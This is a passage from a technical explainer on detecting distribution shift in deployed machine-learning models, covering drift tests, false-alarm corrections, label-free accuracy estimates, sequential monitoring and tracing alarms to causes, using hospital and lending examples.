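Lewis's rule recommends investigating when the index reaches 0.1 and rebuilding the model only at 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues also complain that a bank with 500 borrowers will almost never measure an index of 0.25 when the true index is 0.1, but that is consistent with the rule as Lewis described it. They propose testing whether the population has moved beyond a tolerance the bank sets in advance, for example five percentage points in any category. Ideally, the bank would base this tolerance on how the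 change affects the model's errors.

### Many features at once

Testing each input to a risk score with 200 inputs takes 200 tests. If each test uses the 5 percent significance level and nothing has changed, an average of about ten will give false alarms on each run. If the tests were independent, only about one run in 28,500 would have no false alarms. Inputs such as blood test results tend to move together, so false alarms cluster in certain runs. The average is still ten, but many runs may have two or three false alarms and an occasional run may have several dozen.

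The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the run at or below 5 percent, whether or not the features are related. It also makes each test less sensitive. For the KS test, the gap must be about 56 percent larger to raise an alarm than without the correction, or the operator needs about 2.4 times as much data to detect the same gap.

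A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that have not changed. The usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the kth a limit of 0.05k/200. It then flags every feature up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0006, and all the others exceed their limits. The first three limits are 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.00075, so the procedure flags three features where Bonferroni would flag one. DataEval recommends Bonferroni when a single changed feature would trigger action, and controlling the false discovery rate when the aim is to find out which features changed. Both corrections cover only a single run, so repeating the run every day creates further false alarms, which need a separate remedy.

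Like stored histograms, tests of single features miss changes in how features occur together. Suppose half the reference patients are young with healthy kidneys and half are old with kidney disease. In the live data, half are still young and half still have kidney disease, but the four combinations of age and kidney health are equally common.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this by comparing whole patients. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a high number to similar pairs and a low number to dissimilar ones:

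MMD² = average k(reference, reference) + average k(live, live) − 2 × average k(reference, live)

Let k be 1 if two patients match on both age and kidney health, and 0 otherwise. Two random reference patients match half the time. Two random live patients match a quarter of the time, as do a random reference patient and a random live patient. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were identical. For continuous data, the common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets σ to the median distance between the pooled points.

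To get a p-value, the operator pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "live", and recomputes MMD many times. The p-value is the share of results, counting the original one, that are at least as large as the original. The number of shuffles therefore limits how small the p-value can be. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses 60 to 80 shuffles, so its p-values can't fall below about 1 percent. That is enough for a single test at the 5 percent level, but a test at the 0.025 percent level would need at least 3,999 shuffles. MMD compares every pair of points, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the computation. An approximation called random Fourier features, which replaces the kernel with a list of random wave functions, makes the computation grow in proportion to the data.

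The classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell live data from reference data. The operator labels reference items 0 and live items 1, trains a classifier on half of them and measures its accuracy on the other half. If there are equal numbers of reference and live items and nothing has changed, the accuracy will be close to 50 percent. With 1,000 held-out items, an accuracy above about 53 percent is significant at the 5 percent level, whereas with 100 it takes about 60 percent. An investigator can see what has changed by examining the items that the classifier most confidently labels as live. However, the classifier will use any difference between the two sets, including a new file format or a timestamp left in by mistake.

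### Images and text

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and few operators need to know whether a single pixel has become darker. They therefore usually pass each image through a neural network and compare the network's outputs or embeddings.

A classifier's outputs are convenient to test because they already exist. Suppose the risk score flags 80 percent of patients who will deteriorate and 10 percent of those who won't. At the hospital, where 10 percent deteriorate, it flags 17 percent of all patients. At the clinic, where 2 percent do, it flags 11.4 percent. Under label shift, the 80 and 10 percent rates stay fixed, so an operator can also calculate the 2 percent from the 11.4 percent before seeing any outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes this method, called black box shift detection. It works only if the classifier at least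 partly distinguishes the classes, and the calculation is wrong if the inputs typical of each outcome have changed too.

DataEval also offers a test on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible classes. A change in lighting that leaves the predictions as confident as before does not trigger the test. But it also misses new images that the model confidently misclassifies.

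For the bank's chatbot, an operator could turn each message into an embedding and run MMD or a classifier test on this week's messages and the reference messages. The result depends on the embedding. If it groups messages by subject, a change from polite to hostile questions about mortgages may barely affect the result. Sorting messages into topics and running a chi-squared test on the topic shares is cruder but easier to act on, because the operator can see, for example, that questions about missed payments have doubled. Which approach works better on real chatbot traffic is uncertain, because the main comparisons described below used images and tables.

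### "Failing Loudly" and later comparisons

Rabanser and colleagues ran an influential early comparison using two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They altered test images by adding random noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, or by making small changes designed to fool a classifier. In other trials they removed images of one class. They altered 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images and repeated each trial with five random splits of the data.

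The tests used raw pixels, several compressed versions of the images, or the outputs of a classifier trained on the original images. The percentages below are the share of simulated shifts that each method detected at the 5 percent significance level. The KS tests use the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | 100 live images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
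| KS on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |

The team was surprised that separate tests with such a strict correction did about as well as MMD, which considers all dimensions together. The best method, KS on class probabilities, was also one of the easiest to run for anyone who already had a classifier, but it often missed small or partial changes. With 1,000 images, it detected 84 percent of shifts that affected every image and 54 percent of those that affected a tenth of the images. When the team removed images of one class, the method detected the change in 7 percent of trials with 100 images and 70 percent with 10,000.

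The tests also found a shift that nobody had introduced, between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2026 with three of the methods. Their detection rates differed from the originals by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so the published results seem sound. The methods behaved very differently on Trendyol's table. The table had no real outcomes, so the team added an artificial yes-or-no label to each row, then changed the labelling rule in part of the data without changing the inputs. Each batch had about 2.75 million rows.

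MMD with random Fourier features did best. When the new rule flipped 5 to 10 percent of labels over a whole trial, the test flagged 80.4 percent of the altered batches and 3.2 percent of the unaltered ones. When it flipped fewer than 0.6 percent, the test flagged none of the altered batches. The reported false-positive rate is probably a little too low, because the team calculated it partly from the 29 unaltered batches they had used to set the alarm threshold. Ordinary MMD, which could handle only small subsamples, flagged 98.4 percent of the unaltered batches.

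Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to live monitoring. Only the artificial label changed, and the tests included it, so a monitor given only the inputs would have had nothing to detect. The KS test's failure also came mainly from the identifier columns, where a gap of about 20 percentage points masked the 6-point gap in the label. In "Failing Loudly", KS had worked well on class probabilities and random samples. The different results are therefore a reason to clean and sample data carefully, but weak evidence against KS itself.

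In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared ready-made tools on much smaller windows. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. On one of these, a small network's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between cumulative curves where KS takes only the largest gap, consistently detected the change from as few as 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance missed most windows of that size but improved with 32 and 64 images. The comparison scores each test only by the share of shifted windows it flags, so a test that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

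### Scores for single inputs

Unlike a batch test, an out-of-distribution score can help check whether an individual patient is unlike those in the reference data. Each input gets a score, and the operator flags inputs with scores beyond a threshold. If 1 percent of reference inputs exceed the threshold, 10,000 ordinary inputs will still produce about 100 flags.

The simplest score is softmax confidence. A neural network classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one. The operator flags inputs whose highest probability is low. This can miss unfamiliar inputs, because the probabilities cover only the classes the network was trained on. A network trained on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between them even for a photograph of a lorry, and it may give "dog" 99 percent. The method can also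 flag typical inputs, because low confidence is sometimes correct. For example, a patient with a 50 percent risk of deterioration may be typical of the patients in the reference data.

The energy score uses the logits zᵢ directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(zᵢ)

Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low energy. If one image has logits of 10 and 5 and another has logits of 2 and −3, softmax gives both a highest probability of 99.3 percent, because it depends only on the difference between logits. Their energies are about −10 and −2, which suggests that the second image is less familiar. The energy score fails when an unfamiliar input contains strong cues for a known class, because ordinary training does not force a network to produce small logits for unfamiliar inputs.

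Mahalanobis distance works on embeddings. For an embedding z, and a class whose embeddings have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. The covariance matrix describes how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose an embedding has two numbers with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) is at a distance of about 2.1, but (2, −2) is at 8.9 because the two numbers rarely have opposite signs.

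The method assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud, and it can miss anything the embedding leaves out. If a chest X-ray model has learned to ignore bones, an unusual fracture may barely change the embedding. The distance can also reflect features that don't help distinguish the classes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes a relative version that reduces this problem by subtracting the distance to a single cloud fitted to all classes.

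Almansour and Tonguz tested six single-input scores on the aerial photographs. The six included softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance but not energy. They measured how well each score separated familiar from shifted images using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, with Mahalanobis distance the highest. At a recall of 95 percent, the scores had false-positive rates between 83 and 88 percent, which would make them nearly useless for deciding which images to send to a person. The test was hard because they kept only the types of scene that both collections contain, so every shifted image showed a type of scene the network had learned to recognise. The network still classified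 84 percent of the shifted images correctly.

Scores this weak can still support a good batch test. An AUROC of 0.72 means that a score gives little evidence about a single image, but with 64 shifted images and a large reference set, 0.72 is about six standard errors from the 0.5 expected by chance. A KS test on the scores would probably detect the new photographs within a few dozen images, but it would not identify which ones the network got wrong.

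## Estimating whether a change has made the model worse

A hospital that detects a shift in its patients still has to decide whether to keep using the score. It could compare recent predictions with what happened to the patients, but these outcomes, or labels, often arrive late or never. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, this is why operators commonly track shifts in the data instead. Many shifts do no harm, though, and retraining after each one would be expensive.

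Waiting for labels can also leave a decline undetected. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the decline of a classifier for mental health data, with an alarm set to go off when precision fell more than 5 percent below its starting level. The alarm went off soon after the decline began if labels arrived immediately, but with realistic delays of months or years, it never went off before the simulation ended. Tests on the inputs didn't reliably detect the decline either. KS tests found no significant change in the three most influential features, and a distance measure calculated for all 22 features gave occasional alarms unrelated to the size of the drift.

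### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence (its highest class probability) matches how often it is right. For example, it is right in 80 percent of the cases where its confidence is 80 percent. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate live accuracy without labels. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, relies on this principle, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). But a network calibrated on reference data is often overconfident on unfamiliar data, which makes the estimate too high.

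Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works like this:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation data. Suppose it is 90 percent.
2. Find the confidence level that 90 percent of the validation cases exceed.
3. Count the share of live cases that exceed the same level. If it is 82 percent, the estimated live accuracy is 82 percent.

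In symbols, the operator chooses a threshold t so that

P_ref(s(x) < t) = error rate on the reference data

and then estimates the live error rate as P_live(s(x) < t). The score s(x) can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when one class gets nearly all the probability.

Some answers above the threshold are wrong, and some below it are right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 validation cases, 40 of the 900 above the threshold are wrong and 40 of the 100 below it are right. The two groups cancel, so the share of cases above the threshold equals the accuracy, 90 percent. If the same proportions held within each group for 1,000 live cases, with 820 above and 180 below, ATC would estimate 82 percent accuracy when the true figure was about 86 percent. The case for ATC is mainly experimental. Its estimates are often close in practice, possibly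 because accuracy at a given confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar data, which would offset this pessimism.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text, after recalibrating each model on its validation data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC with negative entropy and for two alternatives: average confidence, and the rate at which two copies of the model trained with different random settings disagree.

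| Live data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, artificial corruption | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, with new kinds in each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, with new kinds in each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

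In the last two rows, the classes are the same as in training but their members are new, as if a network trained to recognize dogs from terriers and spaniels were tested only on greyhounds. A new kind of patient is a similar change, and one of the main ones the hospital wants to know about. ATC is still the best of the three, but its average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for the hospital's five-point tolerance.

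An artificial problem gives some idea of when ATC works. In it, one feature determined the class, and a second was only correlated with the class. ATC estimated accuracy correctly when that correlation weakened. It overestimated accuracy when the first feature's most extreme values disappeared, which left a larger share of cases near the boundary between the classes.

### Why no estimate works for every shift

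ATC cannot detect a loss of accuracy caused by concept drift. Suppose the hospital adopts a much broader definition of deterioration. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 whom the score correctly classified as safe now count as deteriorating. The patients and their readings are unchanged, so the score's outputs are too. Because 90 percent of cases still exceed the threshold, ATC still estimates 90 percent accuracy, but the true accuracy has fallen to 70 percent. Average confidence fails in the same way. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that NannyML's method typically overestimates performance when the concept changes.

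No method can estimate an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy from unlabelled data without some assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues suppose that an operator knows the reference distribution P(X,Y) and the live input distribution P(X) exactly, as if from unlimited data. They prove that this knowledge determines the classifier's live accuracy only if it also determines the live P(Y|X), which requires such an assumption. If two different P(Y|X) remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and the operator can't tell from unlabelled data which is correct. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier for the live data.

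The estimated error rate also depends on whether the operator assumes covariate shift or label shift. The earlier score flags 80 percent of patients who will deteriorate and 10 percent of the rest. At the hospital, where 10 percent of patients deteriorate, it flags 17 percent of patients and has an error rate of 11 percent. At the clinic it flags 11.4 percent. If this is label shift, 2 percent of the clinic's patients deteriorate and the error rate is 10.2 percent. If it is covariate shift, and flagged and unflagged patients each carry the same risk as before, the error rate is about 8.2 percent. The flags are consistent with both, so the operator has to decide from medical knowledge which assumption is more plausible, or collect some labels.

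### Disagreement as a warning

Many classifiers may fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on inputs that the training data covers poorly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this idea in a monitor called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). D3M returns an alarm or no alarm instead of an accuracy estimate, and has three stages.

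During training, the developers fit a neural network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over logits instead of a single set of logits. The network averages over this distribution to produce its final prediction.

The calibration stage draws a batch of m held-out reference inputs and generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions by sampling from the distribution. It calculates the share of inputs on which each set differs from the official predictions, then keeps the largest of the 5,000 shares. Repeating this 1,000 times with new batches gives 1,000 reference values.

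During deployment, the operator collects m live inputs and calculates the largest share in the same way. D3M raises an alarm if the result is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the reference values. With α at 10 percent, the live disagreement must be in roughly the top tenth of the values from familiar batches to raise an alarm. The operator needs neither labels nor the original training data, so the hospital can still use D3M if privacy rules required it to delete that data.

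D3M is closer to a confidence check than it sounds. It samples a label for each input from the predicted probabilities, which most of the experiments used without adjustment. If the network assigns its prediction a probability of 80 percent, the sampled label will differ from that prediction 20 percent of the time on average, so few sampled labels will differ from the predictions when the network is confidently wrong.

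The guarantee against false alarms covers an idealised version, which searches through every classifier in a family that fits the training data well enough. If a shift is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(d − nε₀²))

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers and ε₀ is a safety margin between measured and true error. The second term vanishes as n grows, whatever the size of the live batch. For a large neural network, though, d can exceed nε₀², and the formula then guarantees nothing.

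"Harmless" here means that no well-fitting classifier disagrees with the model more often on live inputs than on reference inputs. The proof covers two-class problems and assumes no concept drift, so it doesn't apply to the hospital's new definition of deterioration. More disagreement also doesn't prove that the model is worse. The paper's argument that it does requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its probability can rise by no more than that distance. If the alternative classifiers disagree with the model about greyhounds, D3M may raise an alarm even when the model happens to be right.

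The test can also miss a harmful shift if the largest possible disagreement is no greater on live inputs than on reference inputs. Recall then stays around α however much live data the operator collects. This is less likely when the original model is more accurate.

The team tested D3M on three public datasets where accuracy is known to fall. For the first, they trained a model on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary and applied it to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. For the second, they trained a model on CIFAR-10 and applied it to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. The third, Camelyon17, consists of lymph node slides from several hospitals whose staining and imaging differ. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that D3M flagged.

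| Live inputs per batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38 | 25 | 69 | 93 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 | 45 | 74 | 91 | 99 |
| Camelyon17 | 89 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation between training runs was 33 points, so one hospital's monitor might work well and another's hardly at all. Detectron, an older disagreement method, flagged 82, 83 and 96 percent of batches of 50, but it needs the training data and must adjust a network for each batch it checks. A simple classifier two-sample test flagged 98 percent of the heart disease batches but only 4 percent of the CIFAR-10.1 batches.

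D3M's figures are probably optimistic. The team chose its settings partly by how well they detected the shifts used in the test, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The team also repeated training until it had ten runs with a false-positive rate below 10 percent on familiar data, counted only those runs, and didn't report how many it discarded. An operator can apply the same filter, but will probably have to train the model more than once.

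A fourth dataset covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted death within 14 days. The team trained one version on records from before mid-2017 and ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than other methods did. This was the study's only test on a real shift that did no harm. A second version, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, performed worse as the team added more patients over 85 to the test data, and every method detected the decline. This shift was easy to detect because 7.8 percent of the oldest group died within 14 days, compared with 0.8 percent of the youngest.

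### The trouble with testing every day

All the methods so far judge one batch. A hospital that runs a test every day faces a growing chance of a false alarm. At the 5 percent level, the chance of no false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent, so the chance of at least one is 79 percent. Over a year, a false alarm is practically certain. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes this as a trap because any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if an operator repeats it indefinitely, even if the model is stable.

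Pooling all the data so far and retesting it each day slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a constant 60 percent rate, and recalculated an ordinary 90 percent lower confidence bound as the data came in. The bound had soon risen above the true rate at least once in more than 10 percent of the sequences.

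Such false alarms are common in practice too. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting drift when one language model grades another's output. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams without drift on one dataset and 67 percent on another. An older method, tuned to avoid false alarms, raised them in only 8 and 3 percent of such streams, but it detected a subtle real change in only 8 and 40 percent of streams.

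An operator could spread the 5 percent over time, as the Bonferroni correction spreads it over features. One scheme gives day i a share proportional to 1/i², so that the shares add up to 5 percent over infinitely many days. By day 30, the p-value must be below 0.0034 percent to raise an alarm. This controls false alarms but makes the test very insensitive, because it treats each day's test as a new chance of error even though most of the data is the same as the day before.

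### Tests that stay valid at any time

A better solution is a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the risk score is wrong for more than 15 percent of patients, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 15 percent. Each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.85, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.85. At an error rate of 15 percent, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The hospital can therefore check every hour and raise an alarm if the capital reaches that level.

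If the true error rate is 30 percent, this takes about 42 labelled patients. If it is 20 percent, the gambler has to make smaller bets, and even with the best stake it takes about 330 patients. Real methods have to estimate the best stake from the data. Playing the same game against every possible error rate gives a lower bound on the true rate. The bound is the smallest rate that the gambler has not yet beaten.

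Podkopaev and Ramdas turn such bounds into a test for harmful shift. R_S is the error rate on reference data, R_T the rate on live data and ε the tolerance, as before. The null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

From a labelled reference sample, the operator calculates an upper bound U on R_S, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S. As live labels arrive, the operator updates a lower bound L_t on R_T. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, this bound is correct at every time t. The alarm rule is

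L_t > U + ε

If H₀ is true, an alarm means that at least one of the bounds has failed. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, regardless of how often the operator checks or what kind of shift occurs.

The reference sample needs to be fairly large. With 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound in one of their simulations was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With the same margin, the hospital's measured error rate of 10 percent would have an upper bound of 12.5 percent, and the alarm would go off only if the lower bound on the live error rate exceeded 17.5 percent. A live error rate of 16 percent is harmful by the hospital's definition but would probably never trigger the alarm.

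When the live error rate changes over time, the method uses a different bound and tests the running risk, the average error rate over all live cases so far. This average can hide a late decline. Suppose the score errs on 10 percent of its first 900 patients and on 30 percent after that. The true average doesn't pass 15 percent until another 300 patients have arrived, and the bound takes even more patients to pass it. An operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. It ensures only that the average time to one is at least 1/δ steps, or 1,000 steps if δ is 0.1 percent. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector of this kind, whose expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

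Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit classifier altered images in batches of 50 and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving and distorting the digits was consistently harmful, although it looked like the mildest change to a human eye. In another experiment, a classifier gave each photograph a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the correct one 90 percent of the time. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered an alarm at a tolerance of five percentage points.

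The same approach can monitor calibration. Farran's test checks whether a model's probabilities still match outcomes and estimates when a change began. On a standard artificial benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the range of inputs.

These tests also work when labels arrive late and in batches, though the delay adds to the time before an alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, replaces the true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. It reports that this method controls false alarms well under covariate, label and temporal shifts. But the impossibility result still applies, and an estimator trained on old labels cannot account for a new definition of deterioration.

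### Combining a few true labels with predicted ones

An operator can often afford only a few labels. A hospital might pay a doctor to review ten patients a day while its model scores hundreds. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the sequential test to this situation. A second model, or the monitored model itself, predicts labels for the unreviewed cases, and the true labels correct its mistakes.

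Suppose a second model labels 1,500 patients, and by its labels the risk score errs on 12 percent. For another 100 patients the hospital has true labels as well. There, the score's error rate is 13 percent by the predicted labels and 18 percent by the true ones. The predicted labels make the score look five points too good, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 13) = 17 percent. In general, the estimate at each step is

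R̂ = η · (error on unlabelled cases, by predicted labels) + (true error on labelled cases) − η · (error on labelled cases, by predicted labels)

The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on predictions. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the true labels. The estimate is correct on average for any η chosen before seeing the current data, even if the second model is inaccurate, because the bias in the first term cancels the bias in the last. Accurate predictions reduce the estimate's noise and tighten the bound, so the method sets η from recent data and lowers it when predicted and true errors are weakly correlated.

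The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds R_S + ε. The lower bound on the running risk is the average of the corrected estimates so far, minus a margin that depends on how much they have varied. The operator raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the reference risk plus ε, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ_S + δ_T. Unlike D3M, the method assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but it does require the labelled cases to be a random sample of live ones, which reviewing only flagged patients would not provide.

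Zhang and colleagues measured detection delays with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step:

| Experiment | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm using true labels only | Alarm using true and predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise, labels predicted by a larger network | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Language model given harder questions from step 200 | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

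The predicted labels shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first experiment, and from 250 to 220 in the second. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm on the photographs before the experiment ended. Better predictors led to earlier alarms. With adaptive η, the alarm on the language model came on average at step 509 when a small model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) supplied the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

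These gains are modest, and most of the experiments allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm. That is far more than many hospitals would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay.

### Choosing a method

How many labels an operator can get, and how soon, largely decides the matter.

| Labels | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| For most cases, within days | Sequential test on true errors | Slow to detect small increases |
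| For a small random sample, within days | The same test, with predicted labels added if a good second model exists | Depends on regular, unbiased reviews |
| For most cases, after months or years | ATC or D3M in the meantime, then a sequential test as labels arrive | Can't detect concept drift until then |
| None | ATC or D3M | Can't detect concept drift at all |

The risk score belongs in the first row, because the hospital knows within a day who deteriorated. A lender that waits two years for defaults belongs in the third. The lender should keep its old ATC estimates and compare them with the labels when those arrive, because the past errors are the best available evidence of how far to trust the current estimates. ATC suits an operator who needs an accuracy figure to compare with a tolerance, while D3M suits one who can't keep the training data and only needs to know when to investigate.

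Operators in the last two rows should consider getting labels for a few cases, since even a small random sample can reveal concept drift. The gambler's 330 patients give an idea of how much reviewing this takes. With an error limit of 15 percent and a true error rate of 20 percent, a hospital that reviews ten patients a day would need at least a month to be confident that something was wrong. At one review a week, it would need more than six years.

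## Tracing an alarm to its cause, with cases from medicine and industry

After an alarm, the hospital has to find the cause before it can choose a repair. If it simply retrained the risk score on a month of blood tests recorded in the wrong unit, it would build the fault into the model. An investigator can check four causes in this order:

| Cause | What the logs show | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
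| Broken data feed | Missing, stale or impossible values, often starting just after a software change | Fix the feed and score the affected patients again |
| Changed population | A different mix of patients, with similar error rates within each group | Recalibrate, or retrain if the reference data hardly covers the new groups |
| Changed practice or outcome definition | Similar patients with different outcomes from a certain date | Relabel old cases where possible, then retrain |
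| Use outside the validated scope | Requests from new wards, ages, sites or screens | Restrict access until someone validates the new use |

If the errors are dangerous and the repair will take weeks, the hospital should withdraw the score in the meantime, whatever the cause.

Data faults come first because they are common and fairly easy to check. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Faulty data was the main kind of failure the practitioners described, coming up in six of the seven sessions. Out-of-scope use comes last in the table, but a hospital that has written its intended use as a database query can check it in minutes and might as well do so at the start.

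### Broken data feeds

The investigator notes when the change began, looks for software updates just before that date, and then follows the affected input back through each step that produced it. This can be slow. One team in the discussions spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting for incoming source data. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Two of the seven groups had automatically generated diagrams of the dependencies between tables, and one of them used its diagram to quickly find the filter that had caused a drop in sample size.

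Most organisations already record the version of their code and settings, but a participant complained that nobody automatically compares those records with the monitoring charts. Marking every software change on the same chart as the shift statistic would be an easy improvement.

Comparing subgroups also helps. At a financial technology company, predictions shifted in every customer group, but some groups had more false positives and others more false negatives. The breadth of the change suggested an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in a system that supplied data. Likewise, a wrong unit at the hospital would multiply one test's results by a fixed factor within an hour, on every ward that uses the laboratory. A flu season would build up over weeks and affect some wards and age groups more than others.

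After fixing the feed, the hospital should mark the faulty period in its records so that nobody later uses it as reference or training data.

### Changed patients or changed practice

If the feed is sound and outcomes are available, the investigator can split the error rate by patient group. Suppose 20 percent of the reference patients are over 75, and the risk score errs on 18 percent of them and 8 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is

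0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 10 percent

In the live data, half the patients are over 75 and the error rate is 16 percent, which is beyond the hospital's five-point tolerance. With the old error rates in each group, the new mix would give

0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 8 = 13 percent

The older population therefore accounts for three of the six extra points. The other three come from higher error rates within the groups, so the investigator should look for a change in practice or a difference between patients that age doesn't capture.

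For pure label shift, recalibration takes one line of arithmetic. If the share of patients who deteriorate changes from π to π′, the new odds for each patient are

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For the clinic, this multiplies the odds by about 0.18, which turns a predicted risk of 50 percent into the 16 percent calculated earlier.

If the cause is a new outcome definition, the recorded rate of deterioration instead jumps on the day the definition takes effect. The hospital can apply the new definition to old records, measure the score's accuracy against it and retrain the model if necessary.

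Earlier treatment is harder to correct for, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. The financial technology company avoids the same problem by not acting on its predictions for a small share of its traffic. Two other groups in the discussions could not do the same because of regulation or business risk, and few hospitals could justify ignoring high scores.

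Retraining can also do harm when the change is temporary. The same company described retraining a model on data from a passing event. The model adapted to a pattern that then disappeared, and it performed worse as a result. Before retraining, an operator therefore needs to know about sales campaigns, epidemics and similar events. The monitoring system holds no record of these, so engineers often ask an analyst.

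### Use outside the validated scope

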